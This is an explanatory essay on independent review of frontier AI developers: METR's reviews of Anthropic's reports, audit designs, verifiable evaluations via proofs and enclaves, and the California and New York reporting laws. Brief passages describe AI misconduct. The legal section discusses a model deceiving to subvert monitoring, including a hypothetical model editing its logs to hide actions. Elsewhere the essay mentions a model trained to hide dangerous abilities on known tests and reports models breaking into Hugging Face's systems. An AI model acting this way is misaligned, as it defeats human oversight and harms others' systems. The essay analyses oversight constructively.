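METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) still followed the old terms. The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and Anthropic kept its veto, though it redacted nothing from the review.

Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), the team has six members, with company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic has no veto over the team's published risk analysis.

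METR published the latest review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

The review drew on a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would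 have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the figure was.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR tried to measure this in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for more than eleven weeks, and they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times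 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of Anthropic's research bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted METR's text and whether a finding depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

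In the first review, the redactions were mostly irrelevant to the case. By November they covered much of it, because the risk in question had changed. Evidence that a company's AI is speeding up its research also shows how the company is getting ahead of its competitors, so the facts most relevant to the danger are the ones it has the most commercial reason to keep secret.

| METR's review | What reviewers saw beyond the public report | Anthropic's control over their text |
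|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted passages, internal critique, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Check for confidential information; no changes |
| March 2026, sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; one minor point reworded |
| May 2026, automated research | Survey questions, internal critique, some monitoring results | Veto and redaction; neither used |
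| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Veto and redaction; neither used |
| 5 November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose; heavily used in the companion study |

Anthropic could also withdraw access. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic cancelled this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR could tell the public about the cancellation but had no right to the data.

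### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Anthropic chooses the outside reviewers, but since April 2026 it has needed the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help to choose the company's directors. The policy revision that added this requirement also gave the trust the power to demand an outside review (Anthropic, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and The Next Web both pointed out that the trust had not used this power when the August report came out.

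Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, such as family members, partners and housemates. It also rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment but used free access to the company's models, mostly for data analysis. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The first review contains no statement about payment.

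The policy requires Anthropic to obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions would stop readers from judging its conclusion. The company's executives, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions are that serious. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so its own judgment of whether AI has doubled its pace helps determine whether it must obtain a review. So far Anthropic has done more than the policy requires, since METR reviewed reports in which the company had concluded that its models were below the threshold.

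Other companies have begun to allow similar access. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers risks from developers' internal use of AI. METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence in the pilot than in earlier outside evaluations.

### Risk reports or safety cases

A reviewer can only assess the document that a company has written, and people disagree about what kind of document that should be. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* argues instead for a report of all the significant evidence about risk, whichever way it points, including incidents, broken commitments, employees' views and questions that the company could not settle. The report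 would not have to state how high the risk is. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has an interest in the matter as a reviewer, having examined OpenAI's internal monitoring with METR in 2026.

Redwood's main worry is that researchers asked to write a safety case would have little reason to look for bad news. They would have to argue that a model is safe, under pressure to make their employer look good, and the company would probably go ahead even if they failed. Redwood also expects few companies to produce safety cases that hold up against the most serious risks, so outsiders would learn more from the underlying evidence than from the argument. It doesn't see checking whether a company followed its own policies as a substitute, because it considers those policies weak and vague.

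The company would still need to redact the report, and Redwood proposes that it publish its redaction policy. The policy would let the company remove intellectual property with little bearing on risk, and perhaps very dangerous information, but would require it to flag any redaction that hides something important about the level of risk. Publicly named outsiders without conflicts of interest would check whether each redaction followed the policy. They would also say whether each redaction was reasonable and whether it removed key evidence, since a company could write itself a permissive policy.

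Anthropic's policy does some of this. The company promises to disclose each redaction and to try to give a brief reason, and it asks reviewers to comment. But it says its grounds for redaction "include but are not limited to" legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, so a reviewer would struggle to show that a redaction breaks the policy. The November assessment shows a problem with Redwood's version too. Redwood's policy would protect trade secrets that have little to do with risk, but the secrets that Anthropic removed were highly relevant to risk. Under Redwood's policy, a company would have to either publish such secrets or redact them and admit that it had hidden key evidence.

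The best objection to Redwood's view is that developers should bear the burden of proof, because evidence about new models is thin and companies can hide bad results or avoid looking for them. A risk report that finds no compelling evidence of danger will sound like permission to continue, while a company's failure to show that its model is safe sounds like a reason to stop. Redwood raises this objection itself and agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but argues that they will respond with bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws will not be enough to make anyone act. It suggests that companies could include a safety case in the risk report for reviewers to criticise.

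METR's third review supports both sides. Anthropic made a definite claim, METR found the evidence for it inadequate, and the model stayed on the market, much as Redwood would have predicted. (METR agreed with the claim on other grounds, so it was not asking Anthropic to withdraw the model.) But if Anthropic had presented its evidence, which included a survey of 16 people, without drawing a conclusion, METR would have had no claim to compare it with and could not have found it inadequate.

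Anthropic's reports already combine a chain of claims leading to a verdict with a good deal of unflattering detail. A commenter on Redwood's essay doubted that renaming the document would make its authors more candid, which seems right. Requiring both a claim that outsiders can test and the evidence against it would probably do more. thezvi was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to value them because the August one contained alarming information that the company did not have to disclose.

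### What an auditor checks

In the arrangements so far, the company has decided whether to have a review and what it covers. When an audit is required, the law determines whether it happens and may also determine what it covers. However, "audit" can refer to three rather different jobs.

The narrowest task for an outside reviewer is to check whether the company's published statements are true. The reviewer compares them with the company's records, as METR did when it learned that one person had not answered the survey question. This requires access more than expertise, although the reviewer also has to notice statements that are accurate but misleading, such as "not yet by a factor of 2".

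An auditor can also check whether a company followed its own framework. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review of this kind, limited to procedure, about once a year. The reviewer might answer useful, clear-cut questions, such as whether the company published a risk report every three to six months and shared the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, as its policy requires.

But the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, The Next Web reported. Since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give relevant threat actors significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. An auditor checking compliance would apply the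 new wording and might find nothing wrong. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely. thezvi found the new focus reasonable but worried that it left out other routes to a weapon.

The hardest of the three jobs is judging whether the framework is adequate, including whether the new threshold is a good one. The auditor has to decide which dangers matter, how much evidence is enough and whether the precautions would work. There is no agreed standard for any of this, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same company. Much of METR's work is about adequacy, including its objection that a survey of 16 employees can't rule out a dangerous capability.

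Audits also differ in how thorough they are. Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first level, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the whole company. The top two levels are meant to be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, and the highest would involve continuous verification strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

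The levels help a reader judge how far to trust an auditor's approval. METR's first review, with one staff interview and computing figures that METR could not verify, is probably close to the first level. The autumn assessment, with weeks of work inside the company, is closer to the second. Neither could have ruled out determined deception, because Anthropic controlled what the reviewers saw and could end a line of inquiry.

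### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

California considered a similar duty a year earlier. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. Although the law penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check for them.

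The audits in the California draft would mainly have checked compliance, so they would have been weakest where frameworks are vague. But they would have given every large developer a regular check with the same scope, which voluntary reviews don't. METR's reviews of Anthropic are more probing, but they provide no information about companies that choose not to invite METR in.

### Would a paid auditor be lenient?

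One objection to audits is that a company will hire the auditor most likely to approve of it. An auditor who wants the contract renewed therefore has a reason to be lenient.

The best test of the objection comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required audits and plants chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

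So the objection is well founded, but the problem can be reduced. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging a safety framework, and a second inspector can repeat the measurement. In AI audits, random checks by a second auditor would work best for testing whether statements are true and whether developers have complied, because those questions usually have a right answer. Regulators already inspect the work of financial auditors for similar reasons.

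METR's position shows that removing the fee does not make a reviewer independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation and lacks those supervisors' legal authority.

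According to Bot Mutiny, METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Companies can withhold access from groups like METR if they dislike their reviews, which gives them leverage much as fees do over accountants.

It is unclear from METR's record whether this has made it lenient. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence, corrected a published claim and told the public about a cancelled check, none of which a captive reviewer would be keen to do. But it has also agreed with the company's overall verdict on risk in every review whose conclusion is described here. If the models were low-risk, an honest reviewer and a timid one would both have agreed. Their verdicts would differ only on a dangerous model, when the company would have most to lose from a bad review.

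Redwood says it is not obvious that an outside reviewer is much better than a company's own safety staff, at least where those staff are strong. One advantage, it says, is that the public can more easily criticise a company for shutting out a named organisation than for whom it puts on an internal team. Redwood also suggests letting several groups with different outlooks, chosen under published rules, review the same report. A group might qualify by putting down a large deposit, collecting signatures or being appointed by a government, and its members might have to promise not to take money from any AI company for five years. A developer could then no longer secure a favourable verdict by choosing one friendly reviewer, but more people would see its secrets.

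## Cryptographic and hardware proof of test results

A developer can sometimes prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular automated test without showing anyone the model. In some arrangements, it can do this without seeing the test.

Giving a test owner a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, would expose some of the developer's most valuable property. If the test owner instead sends its questions to the developer's servers, the questions may end up in the training data of later models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

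### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single weight in a model gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the fingerprint or to make a second file that matches it. A developer that publishes its model's fingerprint before a test has committed itself to that model without revealing it. The test owner can do the same with its questions and grading code. If either party later swaps its file, the new file's fingerprint will not match the published one.

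A fingerprint only fixes which files are involved. A developer could commit to its model honestly and then invent the score.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets anyone check that a computation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of these proofs for evaluations of many kinds of machine-learning model.

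In this system, the developer rewrites the model as a long list of arithmetic constraints. For each test question, it then generates a proof that the secret weights produce a particular answer. Each proof includes the fingerprint of the weights, so readers can check that the same model answered every question. Publishing all these proofs also reveals every answer, but the developer can instead publish only the total, with another proof that the answers were counted correctly.

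Checking a proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains one common method, the sumcheck protocol. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. The protocol checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the checker picks a random number and the prover answers with a low-degree polynomial. A prover with a false total has to supply a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few values, so a random number almost always exposes the error.

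Whoever generates a zero-knowledge proof of a test result needs both the model's weights and the test questions, so the test cannot be kept secret from a developer that generates the proof itself.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. Two parties can each send secret files to an enclave and receive only the result.

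Before sending its files, each party should check what software the enclave is running. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key, and publishes certificates that show which keys belong to genuine chips. As the enclave starts up, it computes a hash of each layer of its software and signs the list of hashes. This signed list is called an attestation. If the software's source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild it and check that the hashes match those in the attestation.

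An enclave is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but its guarantee depends on the chip's manufacturer and on the absence of security flaws. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from the timing of a computation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests repeating an audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which to trust. But this makes the files less secure, because a flaw in any one enclave could leak them.

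### From commitment to signed result

Suppose a developer wants to show how rarely its model gives toxic answers. A test owner has 500 secret prompts and a program that grades the replies, and a member of the public wants to check the result. A protocol like that of Schnabl and colleagues would work as follows.

1. The developer publishes its model's fingerprint. The test owner publishes the fingerprints of its prompts and grading program.
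2. An enclave starts up with publicly available software. It creates a new encryption key and signs an attestation that covers both the software and the key.
3. The developer and the test owner each check the attestation. They then encrypt their files so that only this enclave can open them.
4. The enclave computes the files' fingerprints, runs the model on the prompts and grades the replies. It finds 12 toxic replies, or 2.4%, which is the rate that Schnabl and colleagues measured for a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1.
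5. The enclave signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. The reader checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those from the first step.

If the enclave is sound, the reader knows that the committed model produced 12 toxic replies to the committed prompts, according to the committed grading program, and that neither the developer nor the test owner could have made up the number.

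The reader still doesn't know whether customers use the model that was tested. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that behavioural tests can't settle this. In the protocol's final stage, the developer also serves its customers from an enclave, which loads only a model with the same fingerprint and signs each reply. South and colleagues propose a check that needs fewer resources: a customer can challenge the developer to prove afterwards that the committed model produced a particular reply. Random challenges would make swapping models risky, though each covers only one reply.

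Even with identical weights, the product may behave differently from the tested model because of its filters or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). An attestation can cover these too. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

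The signed result also doesn't show whether the test is good. The 500 prompts could be so mild that any model would pass. The reader cannot see them and has to rely on the test owner's reputation or on a regulator who has approved the test. If the owner later retires the test and publishes the prompts, readers can use the fingerprint to check whether they are the ones used in the test.

A valid signature also does not show whether the developer left out worse results. A developer could test ten versions of a model and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a frontier lab that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published only the top score. Automatically logging every result would help, as would requiring developers to register each test before running it. A secret test gives some protection because the developer cannot run it without the test owner,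 who can say how many runs there were unless a contract forbids it.

### Costs and slowdowns

In 2024, zero-knowledge proofs were too slow to be practical for large language models. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 parameters, and each step produces one token, or word fragment. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

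Proofs take a lot of computing resources partly because AI chips are built for fast, approximate calculations with small numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often with very large ones. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues note that for one 7-billion-parameter model, proving a single step of fine-tuning used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total.

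Newer systems are far faster. zkLLM, also from 2024, proves a pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model in 803 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closer to a benchmark because it proves that secret weights reach a claimed score on a given text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the output of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents. A test of 500 questions of that length would cost about $32 and take 13 hours.

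Sable does not hide the weights, however. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. By default, each proof covers only one token of output, so FlashProve would suit multiple-choice tests, where the answer can be a single letter, better than tests with long answers.

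| System | Model | Reported cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds for most of the work on 512 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |
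| Attestable Audits, 2025 (enclave without a GPU) | 8 billion, compressed | 1.84 tokens per second | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress.

Proofs also require a change to the model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal numbers, and their results can vary slightly between machines. Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The developer therefore proves the score of the converted copy, so readers need separate evidence that the original would score about the same. Converted copies of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

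Schnabl and colleagues' enclave had no GPU, so it was slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Encryption caused little of the slowdown, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens per second without an enclave.

Enclaves now also work on GPUs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. The largest models need many GPUs, which was still an obstacle in 2025. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the encryption also covers the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

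### Google's double-blind pilot

In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, on the first attempt to use an enclave between a developer and a government institute. It was a rehearsal, with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes. The computers needed just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

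In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both the model's weights and the prompts were real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model in the frontier class. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains benchmarks. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the replies.

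That guarantee was weaker than it sounds. The enclave's software included Google's own, partly secret code for running the model. The plan was to restrict such code to approved operations that cannot send data out of the enclave. Rewriting Gemini's software to comply would have taken too much work, so some of the code went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system from its source.

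The testers therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, which owned both the model and the cloud. The pilot probably protected well against accidental leaks into training data, which are a large part of the problem, but it would have been less reliable against a developer determined to cheat. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and plan to return to them. Their technical report doesn't include the model's scores, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

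Legal agreements and code review took the most effort, and computing power was again not the main difficulty. More trials are likely, since the US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

### Correct arithmetic and safe models

These tools can prove that a score was calculated correctly, but not that the safety claim based on it is true. South and colleagues concede that a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A proof would have certified o3's score of 59% on the virology test without revealing that the easier answer format hid an improvement.

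Grading is a particular weakness because an enclave can prove that a certain grading program ran, but not that its judgments were sensible. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that the choice of scoring method changed the results more than the choice of prompts. In Google's pilot, AVERI's staff graded the replies themselves, so the enclave's record probably doesn't cover the grades.

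A signed result could also look more reassuring than it should. Trask and colleagues hope that checking one will eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows only that the connection is encrypted and also appears on fraudulent websites. A "verified" label on a safety score could mislead people in the same way unless it named the test and whoever had judged it adequate.

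The tools are still useful, even though the objection is right about what a proof can establish, because invented scores, swapped models and leaked questions are real problems. Even a good test reveals little if the developer has trained the model on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide a dangerous ability on those tasks. Enclaves could also let governments use test questions that are too dangerous to show to a company, such as classified ones about weapons.

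The more serious limit is that much of the evidence about a model's safety does not come from automated tests. An enclave could have correctly counted the responses to Anthropic's staff survey about Opus 4.6, but discovering that a response was missing required a reviewer who could question the company.

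## The California and New York reporting laws

Outside reviewers and secure enclaves are useful only if a developer agrees to them, but California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish some safety documents and send others to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of the Californian text. The Illinois law does too, and adds audits.

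### Which companies SB 53 covers

The California Legislature created two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and any later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would therefore be exempt from most of the law, however capable its model was.

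Outsiders often can't tell which companies have crossed SB 53's computing threshold, because many developers don't disclose how much computing power they use and the law doesn't create a public list. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was still unclear whether anyone was complying (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

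From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer can verify that the law applies to a given model. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page has a form for public comments.

### What developers must publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it would treat a model's abilities as dangerous, the precautions it would then take, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and its response to critical safety incidents. The ten also include the risk that a model used inside the company will get round the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new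 version and a justification within 30 days.

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. The state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its September 2025 analysis that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

A large developer must comply with whatever it writes in its framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. But this also gives developers a reason to be vague, since it is hard to show that a company broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

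The second public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement.

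These requirements are far less detailed than the STREAM checklist. A developer could probably satisfy them with a few sentences on each assessment, without saying how many questions the test had, who graded the answers or what score would have changed the company's conclusion.

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must justify each redaction and keep the missing text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check the redactions the way METR checked Anthropic's, so nobody outside the company might ever read the missing text. The five-year rule is probably most useful for preserving evidence in case the attorney general investigates.

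### What the state receives in confidence

Developers must issue a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which means making it available for someone outside the company to use. Models kept in-house need no report, which is a large gap because they can still do damage outside the company. An OpenAI official told the August hearing that an internal-only research prototype was involved when the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

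SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The statute doesn't say how long or detailed a summary should be, so one could be a careful account of the evidence or just a paragraph of reassurance.

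Incident reports go to the same office. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, and there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
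4. A model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The first three categories cover only incidents that have already caused harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft to California under the first category until somebody was hurt. Only the fourth category covers near misses. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), late amendments narrowed the types of incident that developers have to report.

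A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority does not have to be Cal OES.

### What New York changes

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York and California laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both laws also define catastrophic risk in the same way. They differ in how the state collects information and what it can do with it.

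| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that one did |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a fee and a public list |
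| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First annual summary | 2027 | 2028 |

New York's rule on when the reporting period starts may matter as much as its shorter deadline. In California, a company could argue that it hadn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers and engineers had decided that the event qualified as one. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation doesn't postpone the deadline.

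Registration identifies the companies that are subject to the law, at least those that comply. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company's main owners and gives contacts who must answer official inquiries. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, a trivial sum for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. The office must also publish a list of the companies that have filed, which is the more useful part for the public.

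Developers pay for the office through these assessments, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the office can also write rules to implement the act. Under SB 53, Cal OES's rulemaking power over incident reports is limited to designating federal rules that developers may follow in place of the state's. New York's office can do the same, but a developer that reports to federal authorities instead must send New York a copy at the same time. California has no such requirement.

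A company that wants to submit summaries of internal-use risk on a different schedule needs the New York office's agreement, but in California it only has to notify Cal OES in writing. New York's office also has more discretion when passing reports to other government bodies, because it "may consider" the risk to trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials "shall strongly consider" it.

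The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a statement from the act's sponsor, lists wider access to incident reports among the law's advantages over California's. This can only mean access for officials, because incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law and stay exempt after the office shares them with another agency.

### One incident, from company to public

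Suppose that on 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that a model used inside the company has been editing its own activity logs to hide its actions from the monitoring system. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this.

The developer itself first has to decide whether the event qualifies. Editing the logs is plainly deceptive, but California requires a report only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". If the developer decides that it doesn't, no report is required, and no official learns that the question came up.

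If the answer is yes, the company has until 16 March to report through a confidential web portal, which is open to both developers and the public (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). In New York, it would have until 4 March if the facts were clear on the first day. Both states ask for the same four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to attach the logs, explain the cause or say what it has fixed. If it learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

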